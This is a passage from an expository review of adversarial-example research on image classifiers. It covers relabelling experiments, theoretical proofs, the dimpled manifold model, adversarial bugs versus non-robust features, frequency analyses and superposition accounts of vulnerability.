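The last part doesn't depend on the label, because tₙ · tₙ is 1 whether tₙ is +1 or −1. So every training example adds the same amount, ε⟨u, z⟩, whose sign is the first network's prediction for z. The other part, tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩, comes from the visible image and its assigned label. When the labels are random, these parts have random signs and largely cancel. For a typical z, their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, while the sum of the identical parts grows in proportion to that number. Given enough examples,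 the second network agrees with the first, although half its labels may be wrong. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

When every label is flipped, the visible parts no longer cancel but add up to the wrong answer, and more data does not help. For this case Kumano and colleagues had to assume, based on earlier experiments, that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is close to the claim under dispute. Their main theorem therefore explains the random-target result on its own, but needs this assumption to explain the stronger shifted-target result. They also left open whether the features in the perturbations are robust or non-robust, so the proof does not answer Goh's objection.

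The assumptions are far from the conditions of the original experiments. Near-orthogonality limits the size of the perturbation, and this limit shrinks as the dataset grows. With 50,000 training images, the limit is over 200 times smaller than the usual scale, ignoring constants. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this limit and the condition on the images. Their second proof allows any data, any perturbation budget, a standard one-step gradient attack and a finite training time.

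In exchange, the hidden layer must be very wide. Each parameter then changes so little during training that, for a given input, almost every hidden unit stays on or off as it was at the random start. This is called lazy training, and it makes the network nearly linear in its parameters. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on those that resemble the attacked image, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of pixels and the training time grow. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, before accounting for constants and training time. A smaller width may be enough in practice, since about 100 hidden units were enough on artificial data with 100 input values.

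The second theorem guarantees that the two networks agree on an input if the input is far enough from the boundary of a simplified version of each network and the two simplified versions agree with each other. Whether the simplified versions agree depends on the data, and the theorem does not establish how many real photographs meet this condition.

Alongside the first proof, Kumano and colleagues also ran experiments on real images with deeper networks. In one version they put the perturbations on random noise instead of photographs, so the contents of the original pictures could not contribute to the result. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images for L2 perturbations, where guessing would give 10%.

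| Test images | Random targets | Shifted targets | Perturbations on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The shifted-target figure for CIFAR-10 is close to the original 43.7%. The noise results agree with the theory for digits and clothing, but on CIFAR-10 the network learned nothing from the same procedure. Kumano and colleagues suggested that noise and photographs may differ too much for a network to apply what it learns from one to the other.

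That failure fits the main limitation of both proofs. Their "features" are the training images, added and subtracted, while a deep network also computes more abstract features that an attack can exploit. Results from simple cases may also not hold for more complex data. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a classifier trained on data from two bell-shaped clouds can make no errors on new data even when an attacker has mislabelled almost all of its training examples, but this does not carry over to CIFAR-10. The proofs show that learning from perturbations needs no unusual mechanism, but not that a ResNet-50 learns by the mechanism they describe.

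### A boundary with dimples

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explained the same experiment through the shape of the decision boundary. Natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the space of all possible images. Shamir and colleagues proposed that training first pulls the boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. An attack takes the shortest way across the boundary, which is almost perpendicular to the surface. This would explain why perturbations are so small and why they look like noise instead of the target class.

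One alternative reading of the relabelling experiment considers a task with two classes, cats and dogs. It treats the surface as a horizontal sheet, with everything above the boundary classified as a cat.

1. The first network's boundary passes a small distance h below each real cat and h above each real dog.
2. The attack moves each cat down by 2h and each dog up by 2h, so that both cross the boundary.
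3. The second network trains on the lowered cats with the label "dog" and the raised dogs with the label "cat". Its boundary settles near these displaced images and then bends by h to put each on the side its label requires.
4. The new boundary therefore passes h above the lowered cats, which is h below the real ones. That is where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies real cats correctly.

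The argument works only if the new dimples are about as deep as the old ones. If the boundary passed more than 2h above the lowered cats, it would also be above the unaltered cats, and the network would classify them as dogs. The training set contains no unaltered cats to prevent this.

Some experimental evidence supports the general picture. Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and split ordinary PGD perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough on its own to change the network's answer. The part along the surface was small and hardly affected the network's scores, but it made visual sense. For instance, when the target was "ship", it tinted the ground under an airplane blue, like the sea.

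Shamir and colleagues wrote that their account "does not necessarily contradict" the one based on features, and they linked the perpendicular directions to non-robust features. But the two accounts are not equivalent. If photographs lay exactly on the surface, they would all have the same height, so height could not help predict their class and would not be a useful feature under the 2019 definition. Both accounts can hold if photographs lie only near the surface and their small departures from it differ by class. The accounts also describe adversarial training differently. In the geometric account, it deepens the dimples in a largely similar boundary, while in the feature account, the network learns to use different features.

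Transfer is harder for the geometric account to explain. Shamir and colleagues called it their main open problem and hoped that the common shape of the image surface would help explain it. The feature account already offers a more specific explanation, which is that different networks learn the same predictive patterns.

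## Are some adversarial examples only model faults?

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary attacks change patterns that predict the class, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran described two possible worlds, a framing he got from Ilyas and colleagues. In World 1, adversarial examples are "bugs". The network behaves erratically on inputs that are not natural photographs, and attacks exploit directions unrelated to the classes. In World 2, they are "features". A change that makes a network classify a dog as a cat has something to do with cats, so it should also work on other networks that have learned to tell cats from dogs.

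Engstrom and colleagues wrote that World 1 would be good news, because robustness might then require only better models, such as ones that overfit less. In World 2, better models alone would not be enough. Nakkiran argued that the two worlds are compatible and that image classifiers are in both.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

To show that World 1 is real, Nakkiran needed an attack that succeeds without adding patterns of the target class. Ordinary attacks tend to add some. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that pushes a dog toward "airplane" may well make the picture slightly bluer, whether or not it needs to. Nakkiran used additional networks to hold this back:

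1. Train a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10. This is the network to fool.
2. Train ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same images from different random starting parameters.
3. Run PGD on the dog photograph, but at each step lower the sum L(f, x, "airplane") + average of L(fᵢ, x, "dog").

The first term pushes f toward "airplane". The second penalizes any change that lowers the other ten networks' confidence in the label "dog". That confidence is usually high at the start, so their loss is close to zero and the second term has little effect until the perturbation begins to mislead them too.

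Nakkiran then tested the finished examples on a newly trained network that was not among the ten. He also repeated the shifted-target experiment with them.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained on the examples: true labels | Trained on the examples: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
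| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled f almost as often as PGD did within the same budget, so nearly every image has faults of this kind close to it. The examples rarely fooled the new network, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

The 2.5% is hard to interpret by itself, because the misleading visible content of the shifted-target set might hide a weak but useful pattern. To avoid this problem, Crawford and colleagues also tested random targets. A network trained on ordinary perturbations with random targets reached 62.0%, while one trained on these perturbations reached 11.3%, barely above chance. They therefore contain almost no information about the target class that a new network can use.

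Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result, since they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. The final version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues cites Nakkiran's examples as ones that do not exploit non-robust but predictive features. Engstrom and colleagues also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

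The two sides still disagreed about ordinary PGD. Nakkiran suggested that the gradient has two parts, one that contains features of the target class and one that is essentially random. PGD follows both, so the features in its perturbations could be a by-product that isn't necessary for the attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that if only a small amount of these features leaked into the perturbations, a network trained on them would mostly follow the visible rule, whereas their network did better on the true labels.

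By that test, Nakkiran's own L2 PGD results narrowly support Engstrom's answer, while his L∞ PGD results support the by-product account. He used a smaller network, larger perturbations and ten attack steps instead of a hundred, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. The test is also indirect, because a network may follow the visible rule because it is easier to learn, even if the perturbations contain many useful patterns.

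### Black squares, white squares and wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which, he argued, no feature is fragile, yet standard training produces a fragile network. He used an intuitive notion of a fragile, or non-robust, feature because he considered the 2019 definition empty. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and starts as all white (every value +1) or all black (every value −1). Random noise then shifts each value by up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong.

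Adding up all the values and checking the sign solves this task robustly. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so this rule withstands any change smaller than 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as it memorized the wrong labels.

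Some of this fragility is unavoidable for any model that fits all the labels. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 at any point, so every white test image lies within 0.2 of every white training image with the label "black". A model that has memorized those labels must change its answer somewhere between the two. But this only guarantees a failure within 0.2, and the network failed at 0.01, a twentieth of that distance.

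The same gap appears in a general theorem from *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022). The theorem applies to any classifier that fits a training set in which a random fraction η of the labels is wrong. The proof covers the region containing the data with N balls of radius ρ/2. If the number of training images is well above N·log(N)/η, many of the balls will contain a mislabelled image, and every input in such a ball is within distance ρ of a mistake. An attacker who can move each input by up to ρ can then cause errors on at least a quarter of inputs, whatever the training method.

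For the squares, two balls are enough at a budget of 0.2, one for the white images and one for the black. For realistic images, N is so large that, by Paleka and Sanyal's estimate, the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ handwritten digits to explain an effect that earlier experiments found with 50,000. They also proved that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because on some data a classifier can memorize a huge number of wrong labels and stay robust. The rest of the effect must come from the data or from the way networks fit wrong labels. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less damage than the same rate of random errors, so the squares may exaggerate how much label noise matters for photographs.

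Faults can have sources other than wrong labels. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in certain settings, training a network with one hidden layer leads to a fragile solution even though a robust network that fits the same data exists. Adding or subtracting a single small perturbation reverses the fragile network's classification of every training example. Faults may not even require training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies adversarial examples in networks with random parameters, which have learned no features from any data.

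A more recent geometric account attributes adversarial examples to the very wide range of inputs that a network assigns to each class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes an experiment that starts from images of random noise and changes each one until a standard CIFAR-10 network is more than 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. The resulting images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to it, so a small change can make the network classify the dog as a cat.

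This finding does not settle which world we are in. The images look like noise to people, but they could contain faint patterns that also occur in real cats. The search started from random noise and stopped once the network was confident enough, so the images probably kept most of the noise's variety. In that case, the count of 3,060 mainly shows that a small change can make the network classify almost any noise image as a cat, which is the vulnerability the account is meant to explain.

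### How much of an ordinary attack is a fault?

Nakkiran showed that faults are available to an attacker who looks for them. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks use them. Their measure compares the network under attack with four others that have the same architecture and training but different random starting parameters:

1. Average the four networks' class probabilities for the original image, and do the same for the adversarial example.
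2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge.
3. Divide by the average distance between ordinary photographs of the two classes involved.

Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image of a dog as a cat. A score of 1 means that, as measured by the four other networks, the original and altered images differ as much as an ordinary dog image and an ordinary cat image. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects the attacked network but barely affects the others. Crawford's group calls these low-scoring cases adversarial bugs, though they expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, so any cutoff would be chosen for convenience.

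On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues ran targeted PGD for 100 steps against a standard ResNet-50 and scored only the attacks that succeeded. With an L∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of these scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. It also fell on photographs of house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. They concluded that faults often require smaller perturbations than non-robust features do, and that PGD tends to use features once the budget is large enough to change them.

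The 0.2% describes PGD's results at 8/255, not the number of faults there. With the same budget, Nakkiran found a perturbation specific to one network for 98.6% of images. PGD also keeps lowering the loss after the network has given the wrong answer, so with a large budget it may keep adding patterns of the target class even when a smaller change that exploited a fault had already changed the network's answer.

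Crawford's group also ran a test that did not use the score. They randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured finished adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. The networks had seen the same transformations during training, which encourages them to use features that survive such changes. Ordinary PGD examples still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct answer 85.7% of the time. Nakkiran's examples depend on a precise arrangement of pixels that a small shift or rotation destroys. However, the attacks had not taken the transformations into account, so the result is weak evidence about whether random transformations would work as a defence.

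### Does "shared" mean "in the data"?

The score rests on the assumption that if retrained networks respond to the same perturbation, it has changed a pattern in the data. But retrained networks can also share faults. All five networks in Crawford's comparison have the same architecture, and architecture affects what a network learns. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found that each convolutional architecture is biased towards separating data along certain directions and can have surprising difficulty with a simple task when the useful feature lies along another. A weakness caused by such a bias would appear in every retrained copy and receive a high score.

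The data can also lead different networks to the same fault. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged. These attacks worked partly by changing evidence for unrelated classes, which interfered with the decision inside the network. 5% of attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features differently, but up to 98% transferred when correlations in the data led the networks to similar arrangements.

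Here a shared response does not require a shared predictive pattern. The interference is a side effect of compression, although the data shaped it. The example is not entirely clear-cut, because the same attacks also directly raise the evidence for the target class, and an attack on non-robust features would also be expected to leave the correct answer unchanged.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because two accurate networks may use different predictive patterns. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the example of two models trained on separate halves of the input, where an attack on one cannot affect the other. It also describes an artificial dataset on which two models with access to the same inputs were vulnerable to different small perturbations. Whether a pattern counts as shared also depends on which networks are compared. *Adversarial Examples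 Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of objective.

For Crawford's results, the risk of shared faults is more serious. Four networks with identical training are likely to find the same strong patterns, so a low score is fairly good evidence of a fault in one network. A high score is weaker evidence that the pattern predicts the class. Training a new network on the examples and trying it on real photographs tests this directly. Crawford and colleagues did this for ordinary PGD examples and for deliberately non-transferable ones, but they did not separate the ordinary examples by score. The figure of 0.2% at 8/255 is therefore best read as the share of attacks specific to one network. Some of the remaining 99.8% may exploit faults that all five networks share.

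### Repairing the faults

If faults were the main problem, a training method that removes them should make networks much more robust. Crawford and colleagues noticed that low-scoring examples sit in narrow dips of the loss, where a small random change to the image makes the loss for the attacker's class rise steeply. They then tested a method that might remove these faults, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly. SAM resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the parameters instead of the image.

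| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack: standard | Accuracy under attack: SAM | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10: standard | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

SAM cut the share of low-scoring attacks by more than half at the three smaller budgets. Part of this drop could be because the four comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, more attacks will affect all of them and receive high scores. But accuracy under the weakest attack also rose by almost 13 points, which suggests that SAM did remove some faults.

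Other researchers had proposed that SAM makes networks learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford's group used the four comparison networks to guide an attack and measured the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network of interest. The average L2 distance was 0.38 for both the standard and the SAM networks, and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. SAM seems to have removed faults while leaving the shared features as fragile as before. With a perturbation budget of 3/255, the attack still reduced the SAM network's accuracy to 7.5%. Adversarial training protects against both the faults and the fragility of shared features, and at the same budget the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 87.8% to 83.2%.

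## What do non-robust features consist of?

The relabelling experiments show that perturbations can contain patterns that predict the class, but not what those patterns are. Researchers can calculate what makes one simple kind of feature, a weighted sum of the pixels, useful and fragile. The evidence is less direct for deep networks, where they have looked for non-robust features in fine image detail, small pieces of visible shapes, and the way a network stores information.

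### Features that are weighted sums

Let a be a list of weights, one for each number in the image, and let aᵀx be the weighted sum for image x. The definitions require a feature with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Goh therefore centred the images and divided the sum by its standard deviation on the data, written ‖a‖_Σ:

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ.

An attacker who adds δ to the image changes y · f(x) by y · aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ. This amount does not depend on the image, so one perturbation is the best choice for every image of a class, and its reverse is the best choice for the other class. The furthest that a change of length 1 can move aᵀx is the dual norm of a, written ‖a‖_*. With a budget of ε, the robust usefulness of the feature is therefore

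E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The first term is the feature's ordinary correlation with the label, and the second is a penalty for fragility. For an L2 budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

The penalty is large when the feature varies little from photograph to photograph compared with how far an attacker can push it. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak measurements, a single measurement and the average of all 10,000 have the same dual norm under an L∞ budget, 1, so an attacker can shift either by up to ε. A single measurement has a standard deviation of about 1, so at ε = 0.06 its penalty is only 0.06. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.032 over both classes together, so its penalty is 1.9, which takes its usefulness from 0.95 to −0.95. Averaging removes noise, which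 makes the feature more predictive but also leaves less natural variation for the attacker to overcome.

Goh applied the formula to the photographs of frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much the photographs vary along each one. High-frequency patterns, which consist of fine detail, were less useful and less robust than the others. Patterns that were useful but not robust seemed to be missing from his plot, so he built some by combining singular vectors.

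One construction follows the example of Tsipras and colleagues. It leaves out every pattern above a certain level of robustness, gives each remaining pattern the sign that makes it agree with the label, and adds them up. The remaining patterns are fragile and nearly useless individually, but adding them produces a useful feature that is still fragile. Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

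His other construction mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust pattern has a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.8, while the useless pattern has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation with the label or with the other pattern. Add them, giving the useless pattern 20 times the weight. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the formula gives these values:

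| Feature | Usefulness | Penalty | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust pattern alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mixture | 0.78 | 1.96 | −1.18 |

The mixture predicts the label almost as well as the robust pattern does, because photographs hardly vary along the useless pattern, so it adds little noise. But an attacker can change an image along the useless pattern by much more than photographs naturally vary, and because that pattern has a large weight in the mixture, the change reverses the feature. By the 2019 definition, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, but it gets all its information about the label from the robust pattern and all its fragility from the useless one.

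### An objection to the definition

Nakkiran called the definition "vacuous" because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. He argued that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data. Goh's mixture would be such a feature if photographs did not vary at all along the useless pattern. It would give every photograph the same value as the robust pattern does, but an attacker could still reverse it. The two features would differ only on images that never occur naturally. Which one a network uses then depends on the network and cannot be determined from the data.

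Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures could not explain the result of the shifted-target experiment. Suppose a network recognizes frogs and trucks by a mixture, and an attack changes a frog photograph until the network classifies it as a truck. Only the useless part of the mixture changes sign, so the robust part still indicates a frog although the label is now "truck". A new network trained on such photographs would misclassify real frogs. The new networks in the experiment did much better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that predicts the class by itself.

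Goh had already agreed that the experiments distinguish between his two constructions, even though the definition does not. The reply therefore supports the main finding but does not fix the definition. It also does not show how many of the fragile features in an ordinary network are mixtures, since the new networks needed only some genuinely predictive patterns to reach their score. Goh called finding a definition that excludes mixtures an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it was an important direction for research.

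### Detail too fine to see

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and colour, and the high-frequency waves make up sharp edges, fine texture and differences between neighbouring pixels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after removing all but the high frequencies. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, and the researchers had to amplify the contrast to show what was left. The networks still chose the right category out of 1,000 half the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing and 76.2% for a standard network of the same design on unfiltered pictures.

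This experiment uses no attack and no previously trained network, so Wallace's objection that a new network might be copying an old one does not apply. The labels are the true ones, and the patterns come from the photographs themselves. The faint patterns are probably non-robust as well, because small changes to the pixels could overwrite them, but Yin and colleagues did not measure this. As with the relabelling experiments, the score does not measure how much a standard network relies on these patterns when given the whole image.

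Yin's group also found evidence that non-robust features are not simply high-frequency detail. Ordinary PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10 images contain more high-frequency content than photographs do. But when the researchers added single waves to test images, the standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who cannot use fine detail should therefore still be able to cause errors using other frequencies. For this reason, they argued that JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, should not be expected to work as a defence.

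The balance between frequencies depends strongly on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, these were mostly high. For networks trained on ImageNet, they were low to middle, even without adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, then tested them on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Fine detail may matter more in CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small, but the difference between the datasets persisted when the image size varied.

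Some of the high-frequency content also comes from the attack. Maiya and colleagues point out that an L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns some low-frequency information into high frequencies. When they used L2 attacks, which do not have this side effect, they found the same difference between datasets.

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) made a more direct comparison between the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues and the random photographs those images started from. Images built from an adversarially trained network's features had changed mainly at low frequencies, and images built from a standard network's features had changed mainly at middle ones. This fits the finding of *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that perturbations restricted to high frequencies work poorly. *A Spectral Perspective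 towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations still did considerable damage to standard networks without either their high or their low frequencies.

Findings on newer models are much the same. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, depend on middle to high frequencies. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard vision transformer, a newer type of image network, relies less on high frequencies when trained on ImageNet than its CIFAR-10 counterpart does. Frequency describes where some non-robust features are but does not define them. The effect of fine detail can also depend on the rest of the image. In *Natural Jammers* (2026), high-frequency content that misled a network in one photograph misled it only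 0.17% of the time when moved to another.

### Pieces of visible shapes

A pattern that looks meaningless by itself may be part of something people recognize. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that this is true of many non-robust features. They distinguished three types:

- Type A features are robust and usually respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog.
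- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive pieces of those same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have no connection with any robust feature.

Springer and colleagues looked for Type B features by taking networks that had learned from non-robust features and testing them on images in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would perform at chance. But if non-robust features are pieces of robust patterns, images rebuilt to contain the robust features of a cat should also contain some of those pieces, and the networks should classify the images as cats more often than chance.

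They trained one network on a random-target set and another on a set that, like the shifted-target set, gives every class a fixed wrong label. Any robust features the second network learns should therefore lower its score. They made the test images with the robust-set method, using features from networks adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, which has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet but images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

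| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed wrong labels | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Guessing evenly | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

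Every score on the rebuilt images is above chance, and Springer and colleagues concluded that Type B features exist. The CIFAR-10 figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The random-target scores of 21% to 23% are no higher than the 23.5% that Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone. Fixed wrong labels guard against this leak, but with them the network beat chance by only one to four percentage points. A coarse visible cue, such as the difference between animals and vehicles, might explain a margin that small.

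The ImageNet-9 scores with fixed wrong labels are about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing, which is harder to explain by a leak. However, if dogs are as common in this test set as in the ImageNet categories behind it, a network could beat 11.1% by answering "dog" more often. The experiment makes Type B features plausible, but it does not show what share of non-robust features are Type B. Springer and colleagues also did not claim that Type C features are absent.

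They also found that networks share slightly robust features more than fragile ones. A standard network correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from another standard network's features. When the features came from a network trained to withstand changes of only 1/16, the figure rose to 79.9%. We would expect this if each standard network learns its own selection of the many small pieces that could identify a dog, while they all learn the larger pattern.

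If so, attacks made on slightly robust networks should transfer better, and they did. When attacks could change an image by up to 2 in L2 norm, those made on a standard network rarely caused networks of other designs to predict the attacker's chosen wrong class, while those made on the network trained to resist changes of up to 1/16 succeeded much more often. This refines the 2019 explanation of transfer but is consistent with it, because a feature that survives a change of 1/16 can still be fragile against a change of 2.

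### How small interferences add up

A different explanation starts inside the network. At each layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many researchers assume that each feature i has its own direction vᵢ in this space, of length 1, and that the point is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ with which its feature is present. The network reads feature j by measuring how far the point lies along vⱼ. In the notation of Stevinson and colleagues, the reading is

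aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The rest is interference, which disappears if the directions are all at right angles to each other. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. If a network stores 100 features there, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap. Even the best arrangement leaves a typical overlap, vⱼ · vᵢ, of about 0.2.

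Interference between features is manageable in ordinary images because each image contains only a few of them. Suppose five features other than feature j are present at strength 1. Some overlap positively with feature j and some negatively, so their effects partly cancel. The remaining interference is typically about 0.45, and the network can learn to ignore readings below some threshold.

An attacker can instead change all 99 other features slightly. Suppose each one changes by 0.05, upward if its overlap with feature j is positive and downward if it is negative. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading, but together they add about 1, so the network reads feature j as fully present although it is absent. Changes of the same size in random directions would add only about 0.1. The attack can do the same at the next layer, so the errors can build up through the network.

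Many small coordinated changes add up here, as they did with the 10,000 weak measurements. But each of those measurements predicted the class, while the 99 features don't have to be related to it.

### Experiments with small models

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in a model that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them. They trained 30 models, controlling superposition by varying how often each feature was present in the data, from always to a tenth of the time. When features are usually absent, interference rarely harms the reconstruction, so the model stores more of them. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

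The one exception to the trend was a drop in vulnerability when features shared dimensions in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Each feature can then only lower the other's reading, and the model sets negative readings to zero.

Adversarial training also reduced superposition. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the standard model had about twice the average interference. Many of the adversarially trained models were also more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

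Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi gave the same kind of model 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested. Standard training dropped none at two of these levels.

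The clean result depends heavily on the set-up. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. This budget is roughly 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attack could completely overwrite any weak feature. The model also lost little accuracy by dropping a weak feature. It has no classes to predict, so "non-robust" here means weak, rather than useful for classification but fragile. The experiment shows that the two explanations could be linked, but it doesn't show that image classifiers work this way.

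Stevinson and colleagues used a small classifier for which they could calculate the best attack. To push an input from class j to class k, each input value should change in proportion to how far its direction points toward k and away from j. The perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0. In this task, superposition was enough to create the vulnerability. Giving the network as many dimensions as classes removed the superposition and the vulnerability with it. None of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

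### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so researchers can measure its superposition only indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition should make the activity harder to reconstruct. On ImageNet, the reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for a standard one. PGD attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last group of layers, the average number of active entries rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for attacked ones.

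Both results fit the theory, but neither rules out explanations other than superposition. Adversarial training might make a network's activity easier to reconstruct in some other way, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. Attacked images also differ from the images used to train the autoencoders, and that difference alone might activate more entries. One-step attacks raised the number of active entries in the same layers only to 128.

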